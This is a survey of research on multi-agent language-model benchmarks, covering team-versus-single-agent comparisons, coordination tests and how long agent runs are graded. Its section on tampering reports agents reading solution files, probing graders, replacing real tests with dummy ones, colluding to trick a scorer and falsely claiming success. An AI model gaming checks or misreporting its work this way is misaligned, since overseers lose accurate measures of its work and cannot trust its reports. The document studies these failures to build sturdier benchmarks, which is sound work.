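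In two of those combinations, the lone agent scored clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team will help. The team lost by 22 points in one and 13 in the other. Without the token limit, the 22-point loss became a tie, but the team typically wrote 5.5 times as many tokens as the lone agent. The 13-point loss shrank only to 10 points.

However, the team had a serious handicap. Its orchestrator could not see the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders exactly as written, far below the researchers' minimum of 90%. The result is good evidence that the 45% rule does not apply to every team in every setting, but a better-built team might have done well.

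### Holding money or time equal

More recent studies also find that most teams gain little. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for all of them. One workflow, EvoAgent, scored 79.7% overall, against 76.7% for the single agent. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent.

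Some teams did worse than the single agent overall but much better on particular tasks. A workflow called ChatEval was 22 points better at following detailed instructions, though it used 4.3 times as many tokens. Debate was nearly 10 points better on short programming problems but 2 points worse overall. Fu and colleagues recorded token use but did not equalise it, so EvoAgent's 3-point gain does not show that a team uses tokens better than a single agent.

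Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) used newer models and larger jobs. The agents built 50 web applications from written specifications, and a grader tested each one by clicking through it. In the team version, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. Each set-up ran once at medium and once at maximum reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting.

| Model and effort | Score: alone / team | Cost per application: alone / team | Minutes: alone / team |
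|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

The smallest increase in cost from using a team was 1.8 times and the largest 5.1 times. Of the differences in score, only GPT-6 Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant. In that case the team clearly wins at equal time, since both versions took about 12 minutes, but its advantage nearly disappears at equal cost. The single agent scored 77.6% for $1.22 and 89.0% for $4.82, so at the team's price of $3.07 it would probably have scored about 83% to 85%. This estimate interpolates between only two points, so a run at an intermediate effort level would be a better test.

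Most of the extra money went on rereading stored tokens. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5's subagents read a median of 224 million of them per application, while the single agent read 55 million. The team was also slower than the single agent, because its lead wrote a shared plan first and then sent out builders and testers in waves. GPT-6 Sol's lead, by contrast, handed out the parts in the first few minutes.

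A single agent can also be the more expensive option. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents on past machine-learning competitions, where a good enough result earns a medal. Every system used the same model and had 24 hours and one graphics processor. With the open model GLM 5.2, a single long session with a few simple tools won medals in 62.5% of competitions. The best of four published harnesses, which add features such as search procedures and specialised agents, won medals in 47.1%.

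The two systems had equal time, but the single session used about $12.12 worth of model calls per run, compared with $1.95 for one of the rival harnesses, because it re-sent its growing history at every turn. But renting the processor for a day costs $24 to $85, so the total bills differ by at most about 40%.

In a further experiment on 14 competitions, Brilliantov and colleagues added one kind of teamwork at a time:

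| Set-up | Medals, using the submission the agents chose | Medals, using their best submission |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One session that can start subagents | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three parallel sessions | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

The three separate sessions produced medal-winning work as often as the single one, but they were worse at recognising it. The gap was much larger when they exchanged messages. Of the three changes, only the drop to 33.3% is too large to attribute to chance. All three sessions shared one processor, which may have slowed them down.

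### Communicating agents against independent ones

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for teams. Each team consists of several identical agents with no orchestrator. They get the same problem and a shared folder, where they post findings, failures and scores. Each agent has to declare a different approach at the start, and should adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result. The paper compares a team of *k* agents with the best of *k* agents working separately.

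The first test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games whose rules the player has to discover. Three communicating agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 4.6% of games on average, while three independent ones solved 1.4%. With five agents, the averages were 8.0% for communicating agents and 2.2% for independent ones. It took 13 independent agents to match the team of three (4.3 times as many) and 33 to match the team of five (6.6 times as many).

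The score for independent agents is a calculation from 64 solo runs of each game. With *s* successes in *n* runs, the chance that at least one of *k* agents succeeds is:

best of *k* = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. On the game FT09, lone agents succeeded in 6 of 64 runs, which gives a 39.9% chance that at least one of five runs succeeds. The team of five solved the game every time.

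The figure of 33 is fragile, however. The team of five solved only four of the 25 games, and two of them, FT09 and LP85, supplied more than four-fifths of its score. Lone agents never solved LP85, and they solved each of the other two games once in 64 runs. If they had solved those two games twice each, about 21 independent agents would have matched the team, but no number would have been enough if they had never solved them. The team's advantage on LP85 is much more secure, because the team solved that game in 65% of its 20 runs.

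Extra compute does not explain the result. The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents, but it took 33 independent agents to match the team of five, and they used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. Park and colleagues also gave a lone agent five times the usual number of actions on two games where communication had helped, and it still did worse than the team. But when five agents shared one agent's normal allowance, the team did worse than the lone agent.

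The same approach worked on longer problems. In one, agents had to pack irregular tiles into the smallest rectangle they could. Sixty lone agents and 20 teams of three had the same total time. The best team filled an average of 94.5% of the rectangle, while the best lone agent filled 88.3%. One agent in that team suggested placing each tile where it touched the most others, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster version and took the lead. A third then improved the rule by also counting contact with the walls.

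### Why some teams gain and others lose

Agents that exchanged messages did much better in Park and colleagues' study but much worse in Brilliantov and colleagues', most likely because the feedback differed. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent knows when it has cleared a level, and in the packing task a separate program scores every submission, so an agent can tell whether another agent's idea is worth adopting. In the machine-learning competitions, agents had only their own noisy estimates of how well a submission would do.

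Park and colleagues themselves found a similar limit on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where two communicating agents did no better than the best of two independent ones. Agents on this benchmark often can't tell which of two partial solutions is better. The studies also used different models and communication rules, so a direct test would run the same task with the score visible to some teams and hidden from others.

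The size of each agent's share of the budget matters too. In *MECoBench* (2026), where agents work together in simulated physical environments, performance under a fixed budget of steps rose and then fell as the number of agents increased from one to five. If the migration's eight subagents had to split a budget that barely covers one agent, each might run out before it finished reading its module.

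Agents also need something to tell one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents start with the same information and get no outside feedback, their messages cannot add any new information. The messages may still help a model make better use of what it has, but so might longer reasoning. In the migration, an agent that has run a module's tests knows something the others don't, but it still has to pass that on, and the others have to use it properly. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, each agent held part of the evidence, and their debates scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

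Finally, a team needs room to improve on the single agent. Claude Opus 5.5 alone passed 91.5% of the tests on its web applications. Consistent with this, Ke and colleagues found on MASBench that weaker subagents gained more from teamwork than stronger ones.

### When the harness differs as well

A harness for teams usually includes things besides subagents, such as extra tools, longer instructions or descriptions of specialist agents. These can change the score even if the orchestrator never delegates.

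*EvoHarnessBench* (2026) measures this effect by keeping the model and tasks the same while the harness grows. An agent starts with a basic set of tools, skills (reusable instructions) or specialist agents, and gets more of them over three to six stages. The benchmark has 802 tasks, 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialist agents. At each stage, the agent sees everything added so far, including much that it doesn't need.

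Agents often got worse at tasks from earlier stages. Salesforce Research, which built the benchmark, reports that the largest loss, 34.7%, came from adding specialist agents on tasks taken from Agents' Last Exam. The model had not changed, so the likely cause is that the orchestrator had more options to choose between and more opportunities to delegate badly.

Comparing a team in a large harness with a single agent in a small one therefore mixes the effect of the team with the effect of the harness. MS-Eval makes this comparison, so some of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21.7-point loss may come from the six specialists and the instructions about using them.

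Yang and Shi designed a third set-up that helps to separate the effect of dividing the work from that of the extra planning and reviewing. A single agent goes through the same steps as their team, under the same token limit, but does everything in one context. If it does as well as an ordinary single agent while the team does worse, the loss comes from dividing the work rather than from the extra steps. The control is imperfect because this agent could see the tool definitions that the team's orchestrator could not.

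For the migration, a benchmark could compare an ordinary agent, an agent with the team's tools and planning steps but no subagents, and the full team. It would run the comparison twice, first with the same spending limit for all three and then with the same time limit.

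## Measuring communication and shared work among agents

Eight subagents could port eight modules without exchanging a message, provided nothing that one of them knows or does affects the others. To test coordination, a benchmark needs tasks where this isn't so. The library migration could go wrong in at least four ways:

- One agent holds information that another needs, such as an undocumented change in the new library.
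- The agents have different abilities, for example if only one of them can run the full test suite.
- They share a limited resource, such as a test server that runs one job at a time.
- Their edits conflict, as when two subagents give a shared function different names.

Timing can matter too. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) includes some tasks that require several agents to act at the same moment and others that require a handover.

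MultiAgentBench covers several of these needs at once. According to *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), its scenarios include three agents editing a shared codebase, five writing a research proposal and nine playing Werewolf, a game of deception. The benchmark scores task success and coordination quality separately. Most newer benchmarks focus on one need, which makes failures easier to explain.

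### Facts split among agents

OrchBench only simulates the harm when a plan leaves out a handover. In Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, real agents have to exchange the information. The benchmark divides the data for 30 kinds of algorithmic problem equally among 2 to 100 agents, and every agent has to submit the complete answer. To find the largest number, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. To sort a list, any agent may need data from any other. The comparison is with a single agent that gets all the data:

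coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Agents in the team | Collecting results: alone / team | Sorting and similar: alone / team |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 26.7% / 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% / 10.0% | 10.0% / 0% |

With two agents on the sorting problems, the coordination cost is 1 − 41/80, or about 49%. The lone agent also does worse in lower rows of the table because the total amount of data grows with the size of the team, so only a comparison within a row isolates the effect of splitting the data.

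In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents had at least as much trouble collecting data as combining it. In the logs, an agent submitted too early in 37% of the runs they classified, once after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 29%, agents had received everything and still calculated wrongly, in one case submitting 619 instead of 620. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents gather information well but fail to combine it, citing DeepSeek-V3.1's partial-credit score of 88% on the collecting problems, where its success rate was 62%. That score is weaker evidence than the logs, because partial credit goes to answers close to the correct one, which an agent can reach without having all the data.

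HiddenBench tests group decisions instead of calculations. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) bases the benchmark's 65 tasks on "hidden profile" experiments. *Consilience* (2026) traces these experiments to 1985 work by the psychologists Stasser and Titus. Every agent gets the same shared facts and a private clue, and the group discusses the options before choosing one. Suppose all the agents know that one software library is fast, and each also knows of a different serious fault in it. If they discuss only what they all know, they will choose the wrong library. According to *Consilience*, groups of language models repeat many of the mistakes human groups make in these experiments.

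### AgentWorld: which actions helped

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents different abilities as well as different information. The benchmark has 100 tasks for 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. The paper's stated length is more than 50 rounds, but the tasks' round limits range from 25 to 55 and average 38. In each round, every agent takes one action, such as gathering wood, handing over an item or sending a message. Agents can't see one another's observations or past actions.

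In one task, a wizard needs a magic staff. A lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker cuts them into sticks, and the wizard combines five sticks with a bead. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 52% of all tasks.

A team can succeed even if most of its members do nothing useful, so Shu and colleagues also estimate the share of actions that contributed to success:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the record of a run and marks the actions that directly achieved the goal, such as crafting the staff.
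2. It then works backwards one round at a time. It marks an action if that action helped to make an already marked one possible. Giving logs to the woodworker gets a mark because the woodworker later made the sticks from them.
3. A program divides the number of marked actions by the number of all actions, including messages.

In one run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions got a mark, for a score of 0.44. A failed run scores zero.

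Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.32 across all tasks but 0.61 on those it completed, because each failed task counts as zero. Shu and colleagues' conclusion that less than a third of its actions contributed to success is therefore misleading. DeepSeek R1-70B averaged 0.125 overall but succeeded on 20% of tasks, so its average on those was about 0.125/0.20, or 0.63. By this calculation, all four main models fall between 0.57 and 0.65. Nearly all of the difference in the headline scores comes from success rates, so a benchmark should report the share of contributing actions separately for successful runs.

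The judge seems fairly reliable. A person agreed with 82% of a sample of 84 judgements, and two other judge models ranked the four agents in the same order. The matching order is weak evidence, though, since success rates alone would produce it.

A high share does not necessarily mean that agents worked together, because two agents that each did half of a job without exchanging anything could score 1. Counting how many of the causal links run from one agent to another would measure collaboration more closely. The standard for marking an action is also loose, because GPT-4.1 has instructions to include anything "even somewhat helpful". To show that an action was necessary, researchers would have to remove it and run the task again.

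In tests by Shu and colleagues, Gemini solved 22.9% of tasks without communication, 28.6% with one agent playing all the roles, and 60.0% with one agent reading every message and directing the team. These rates correspond to 8, 10 and 21 tasks out of 35, so they probably come from a 35-task subset on which the normal team solved 19. If so, communication made a large difference (19 tasks compared with 8), but having one agent direct the team added only two tasks. The lone agent may have had too little time, because its average of 28 rounds suggests that the usual round limits applied, and a team of ten takes ten actions in every round.

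### Agents editing one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is that year's most direct test of agents changing the same program. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents are given different features to add to an open-source library. The features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code. The agents work in separate copies of the library and can message each other at any time. At the end, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

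Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that implemented both features. Messages reduced merge conflicts but had no significant effect on success. When an agent opened with a plan, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The agents were often good at agreeing which lines each would edit, but in one failed run they did so without discussing the parameter values that both features depended on.

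On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would occur even without harder coordination if each agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature worked 83% of the time, independently of the others, success would be 69% with two agents and 47% with four. The actual drop was larger, which suggests that coordination got harder.

Changes that merge without conflicts can still interfere with each other, as when two agents each apply the same discount. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) count a test as showing interference only if it passes with each change alone and fails with both. At first, they ran each change against its own tests and the merged program against both sets. If one agent's change broke a test for the other task, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference. Once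 they ran the same tests on each change and on the merged program, interference remained in only one of 834 runs on pairs of related, already reviewed changes to Django, a web framework.

They also built tasks in which an agent had to use a function without knowing that a change had altered it. Interference then occurred in 105 of 108 runs, and a message describing the finished change rescued 89 of the 108. Neither rate applies to everyday work, because reviewers had probably removed conflicts from the first set and the researchers planted them in the second. Xia and colleagues' check would still be useful in CooperBench, which counts an agent's own bug and a clash between two agents alike as failures.

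Much larger teams can improve a shared program. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol agents rebuild existing software within six hours, without internet access or an orchestrator. Each agent announces which part it will do, settles overlaps by message, tests its work and merges it into the common version. If the merge fails, the agent must fix the conflict before continuing. Across five very large programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8 and 28.8% with 128. For the document converter pandoc, the share was 33.9% with one agent and 55.1% with 1,024.

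These gains came at a fixed time, with many times the compute. Park and colleagues found gains from communication even against independent agents with more compute, but Zhan and colleagues report no comparison with agents that never communicate. Their result is still compatible with CooperBench's, because Agensh agents merge throughout the run and can repair what breaks, while CooperBench merges only after both agents have stopped. Their scoring also gives partial credit to a program that passes half its tests, which CooperBench would count as a failure.

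### Agents that serve different users

The agents in these tests share a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users want different things from a shared resource. They compared a team with one agent per user against a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. Their 77 scenarios cover four environments, and they are releasing the 74 scenarios outside the merge queue environment as MAMUBench.

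The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 with agents that could communicate. Scores for the token budget and merge queue are shares of the best achievable value, and those for the clinic are success rates.

| Environment | Coordinator / team | Remedy that worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a token budget | 64% / 30% | a team lead told to maximise value | better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
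| Programmers share a merge queue before a release | 92% / 81% | a lead, a known priority order, and dropping the last change | 97% |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic | 84% / 71% | instructions to book same-day visits and act on what other callers report | 95% |
| Friends share a food order or booking | coordinator honoured a particular request about twice as often | no checkout while messages are unread | 73% of failed runs succeeded when repeated, against 46% with no change |

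In the token-budget environment, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic environment, agents often had information but didn't use it. In most cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient with scattered information in time, at least one agent ended up with all the facts that made the case urgent. Opus 5 teams did better in this environment when agents couldn't message each other and relied on shared patient notes.

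For the shared orders, agents nearly always sent the request to whichever agent checked out, but that agent had the request in context only 47% to 67% of the time. The harness caused part of this failure, because the way it delivered messages let an agent check out before reading them. Allowing only a lead agent to check out did not help, because the lead could still check out before reading its messages.

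The tests of these remedies don't prove that a well-instructed team beats a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's teams stricter booking rules but compared them with a coordinator that had not received those rules and might also have improved with them. The comparison with the original teams is still fair, and it shows that no single remedy works everywhere. Testing more remedies would be expensive, since one pass through the 74 scenarios with Opus 5 teams uses about 3.4 billion tokens.

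### Classifying what goes wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification that gives researchers a common vocabulary for such failures. Its 14 types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists six types under misalignment: an agent may restart a conversation, fail to ask about something unclear, drift away from its task, withhold information, ignore another agent's input, or act against its own stated reasoning.

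Several of these failures appear in the newer benchmarks. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed CooperBench runs and attributed 42% to agents that knew their partner's plan but acted as if the partner would not carry it out, which is close to MAST's category of ignoring another agent's input. Another 32% involved broken promises, and 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In AgentWorld, 23 of 61 faulty messages were out of date or redundant, such as one agent's request for an update on the sticks after the wizard had already made the staff.

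The misalignment group includes cases where an agent acts against its own reasoning, which can happen even when it works alone. In the system that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* examined, these cases accounted for 13.2 of the group's 32.3 percentage points, while withheld information and ignored input together accounted for 2.7. A large total for the group is therefore weak evidence of poor communication.

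Finding a fault in a failed run also doesn't establish that it caused the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later classification, covers only runs with wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the same faults occur in successful ones. Apparent faults can even accompany better results. When agents sharing a token budget stopped or shrank one another's jobs without consent, their teams usually scored higher than in other runs of the same scenario. Labelling successful runs too would help identify which faults cause failure, as would testing a remedy, which Paliskara and colleagues did.

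### Is the separation real?

One agent with all the information would avoid many of these failures, so a benchmark that makes agents work separately may create the difficulty it measures. Results from several benchmarks support this objection. A single agent did better than multiple agents in Silo-Bench and CooperBench, and a coordinator usually did better in Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning in simulated physical environments, a planner that saw every agent's observations did better than separate planners. For agents that serve users, Yang and Shi put the burden of proof on the multi-agent design.

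If one company owns all eight modules of the migration, an orchestrator that splits up closely connected modules has chosen badly, and a benchmark should let it keep them together. If the modules belong to eight companies that keep their code private, no agent can see all of it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that encounters between different parties' agents will become more common as agents take on work in shared codebases and markets. Even when one agent is allowed to serve everyone, it can struggle with a large group. In *Org-Agent* (2026), an ordinary agent using the older model GPT-4o-mini scored about 4.6 points lower on meeting scheduling for each extra user.

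*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) models the separation of roles and information within a company. In each of its 250 bug-fixing scenarios, four or five agents act for different employees and hold private records. Only one agent can edit the code, others must review and approve the change, and another controls the final submission. GPT-6.1 Sol teams completed every required step in 78.4% of runs but fixed the bug in only 35.2%.

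Part of that gap comes from faults in the benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol produced 82 changes that could not be applied to the real program, and 47 of them included lines from a comment that exists only in the benchmark's shortened copies of the files. The harness also failed to give some approvers their database records. Claude Opus 5.5 agents in those roles withheld approval in 120 of 150 runs, which lowered their score for completing the process, though refusing to approve without the evidence may have been right. Repairing these faults and adding a comparison with a single agent that can access every record would show how much of the difficulty comes from dividing the records among agents.

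## Grading a run of many hours, and how many runs a score needs

When the agents finish the library migration, a grader has to decide whether it worked. The obvious method is to run tests on the finished program, but tests miss some defects and don't show where a failed run went wrong. Other methods have gaps too, so some suites combine several.

### Hidden tests and the records an agent leaves behind

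SWE-Marathon grades only the files an agent submits, not the commands that produced them. In most projects, agents can run a visible set of tests as often as they like, but a stricter hidden set decides the result. Desai and colleagues kept some tests visible because programmers normally get feedback as they work, and because the instructions would need far more detail without it.

Depending on the project, the hidden checks may run thousands of small tests, compare the output with an existing program's, measure speed or look for signs of cheating. If an agent also tries the program in a browser, the final score is the lower of the test and browser scores, so a good server can't make up for an unusable interface. Before accepting a project, Desai and colleagues check that the reference solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. They also have an agent look for ways to cheat.

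Tests still miss whatever their authors didn't think to check. On 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, METR (2025) found that agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

Some jobs change records instead of producing a program. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks. In one, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. An agent could tell the guest it has added the request without changing the booking, so the grader compares the final database with the expected one. The booking must contain the request, and the support ticket must be marked as solved. A judge model checks only whether the agent said that the room was subject to availability.

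The agent can reach that final state by any route, but comparing the whole database works only if there is one correct final state. The migration could correctly end in many different programs, so its grader has to test what the program does.

### Partial credit and intermediate checks

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench divides each job into subtasks and takes a weighted average of their scores:

*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … )

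Here *r* is the score on a subtask, from 0 to 1, and *w* is its weight. Li and colleagues report results at two pass thresholds. On the first version, Grok 4.5 solved 28.3% of jobs with a threshold of 0.95 and 19.6% with a perfect score required. Ten of the 17 models solved nothing at the stricter threshold. Partial credit can still distinguish between such models. Kimi K2.6 solved no job at either threshold, but scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on five.

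With a threshold of 0.95, a program can pass despite some mistakes, and the weights determine which ones. If the migration had 20 equally weighted checks, a program could fail one and still pass. That would be fine for a formatting error, but not if a module still called the old library. A program should therefore have to pass every essential check, whatever its total score.

Partial credit can also make results look better than they are. On the 30 tasks in version 2.0 that involve reproducing a program's behaviour, agents averaged 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit. Li and colleagues regard the difference as useful progress that pass-or-fail grading hides. Some of it probably is, but a program that gets two-thirds of the cases right may be of little use. In SWE-Marathon, agents caught cheating could still earn high partial scores on the remaining tests, so Desai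 and colleagues use these scores only for diagnosis.

Version 2.0 also grades the work every 30 minutes to show when a run went wrong. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles where later moves can undo earlier progress. But grading during a run could let the agent see hidden material, so Li and colleagues had to isolate the grader from the running agent and clear its logs before the agent resumed.

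Intermediate checks can also reveal the plan. If agents can see that the grader will look for a list of replaced calls before any porting begins, they know to start with a survey. A hidden check avoids this problem but, like a strict reference plan, still penalises an agent that looks up the calls module by module and ends up with a working program.

This is a serious problem for a benchmark of decomposition, because choosing the plan is part of the skill it measures. The safest approach is to use hidden intermediate checks only to diagnose failures. If the checks count toward the score, they should test something every correct solution achieves, such as each module working with the new library.

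### Comparison with a human reference

A reference solution written by a person shows that a task is possible and gives the grader something to compare with. In one SWE-Marathon project, the agent rewrites a Java program for drawing networks, and the new program's output must match the original's byte for byte. This comparison works only if the reference is correct and the instructions determine the output exactly.

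*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders built for its suite on reviving old software, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model. The paper recommends checking the reference whenever several separately written programs agree with one another but not with the reference.

Estimates of human working time need checking too. Kwa and colleagues found that annotators' estimates for the easiest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, were lower than the times hired programmers took.

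### Models as judges

For work that tests can't easily check, such as a written recommendation, many benchmarks have a model grade the work against a list of criteria. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* compared model judges with investment bankers on 2,464 criteria from 24 tasks. The tasks come from a benchmark that takes a banker five hours per task on average. Two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

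One judge read only the record of the agent's run, and another read text extracted from the files. The paper's own judge, Gandalf, opens a copy of the files in the agent's environment and can run code on them. This matters for spreadsheets because a typed-in number can look the same in extracted text as a formula that updates.

Gandalf's F1 score for finding unmet criteria was 0.864, against 0.852 for the strongest rival, which cost five times as much. If Gandalf marked unmet criteria as met about as often as it did the reverse, about 9% of its verdicts were wrong, close to the 8% on which the bankers disagreed. That error rate is low enough for a score averaged over many criteria. But a typical task has 104 criteria, so Gandalf would get nine or ten wrong per task, far too many if a run had to meet every criterion.

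A judge should also check what an agent reports about its own work. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, the judge traces every reported number to the run that produced it and recalculates it if necessary. Its verdicts on 396 runs had an F1 of 0.82 against human grades. Only one person graded each run, so some of the disagreement may be human error.

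Judges may be as reliable as scripts. On the web tasks in *Back to Basics* (2026), a judge matched a person's verdict on 92.2% of outcomes, and scripted checks did so on 88.9%. The 95% intervals overlap widely, so neither is clearly better.

### How often graders are wrong

Expert review does not remove all the faults in a grader. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of the tasks that passed the screening, and a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

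Zhang and colleagues also tested the official graders of newer benchmarks, mostly by giving them deliberately flawed solutions. One grader in Agents' Last Exam compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if a solution assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

| Benchmark | What the grader received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | reference solution with one block of changes removed | 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to at least one incomplete solution |
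| Agents' Last Exam | counterexamples based on the grader's code | 27 of 82 tasks accepted wrong work or rejected correct work |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | reference results, cut short or corrupted | 6 of 33 tasks accepted a defective result |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use, graded by a model) | the same answer twice | 72 of 500 tasks got a different verdict |
| MCP-Atlas | a correct paraphrase of the reference answer | 47 of 500 tasks rejected it |

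These figures show how many tasks have a grader that can go wrong, not how often it does. Real agents may never submit the flawed solution that the grader would wrongly accept. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 real runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them the agent had done the task (95% interval 6.7% to 16.6%), and in another 4.7% the task was broken. They reviewed no successes, so they could not find wrong work that had passed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 passing repairs and found that only 4 were wrong. Those were small repairs to nearly correct programs, so there was little for the tests to miss.

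Most of the faults that Zhang and colleagues found made graders too lenient, while most of those in *From Dead Code* made them too strict. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues started mainly from flawed solutions, while the other researchers investigated results that looked like model failures. Builders should test for both kinds of error, since they affect a score differently:

measured pass rate = *p* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*

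Here *p* is the true pass rate, *a* is the share of good work that the grader rejects, and *b* is the share of wrong work that it accepts. Suppose *a* is 10% and *b* is 5%. An agent with a true rate of 50% would score 47.5%, which is close to the true rate. One with a true rate of 5% would score 9.25%, and more than half of its passes would be false. Lenient graders therefore distort scores most on very hard tasks, and running the agent more often does not correct this error.

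Harness failures can also distort scores. Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed SWE-Marathon runs and found that 141 had crashed before the agent did anything. ThinkingBox reports such failures separately and does not count them against the agent, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*.

### Tampering and false reports of success

Agents sometimes interfere with the grader. Desai and colleagues used a model to audit 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs. In 13.8% of them, the agent took at least one suspicious step, such as reading a solution file or probing the grader. In 10.2%, it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. The bypass rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

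One agent had to rewrite Kubernetes and pass at least 3,000 tests. It wrote a build script that emptied the real tests when the grader compiled the program, then added 3,005 dummy ones. The grader detected this and gave it zero.

None of the 132 bypasses in the audit earned a pass. This is good evidence that the defences stop recognisable attacks, but an attack that left no trace could have escaped both the grader and the audit. Other benchmarks have been easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. It worked because the graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its submission could modify. Copying the submitted work into a fresh environment would reduce this risk, but the grader would also have to stop the submitted code from changing the tests or their results.

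Keeping agents apart can also be difficult. METR (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents worked together to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

False reports of success are more common than tampering. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 92% of agents' claims to have finished came from runs that never passed. The harness inflates this figure because it makes these agents continue after a claim, so they can repeat it many times in one run. MiniMax M3 made an average of 58 such claims per unsolved run. The share of *first* claims that were wrong would be a fairer measure.

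### How many tasks and runs

Even with a perfect grader, a score from a small suite is uncertain. If an agent attempts *n* tasks once each and passes a share *p* of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 20 tasks and a 50% pass rate, the margin is 22 percentage points either way, so the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 28% to 72%. For 46 tasks and a 15% pass rate, the margin is about 10 points. A margin of 5 points at a 50% pass rate would take about 385 tasks.

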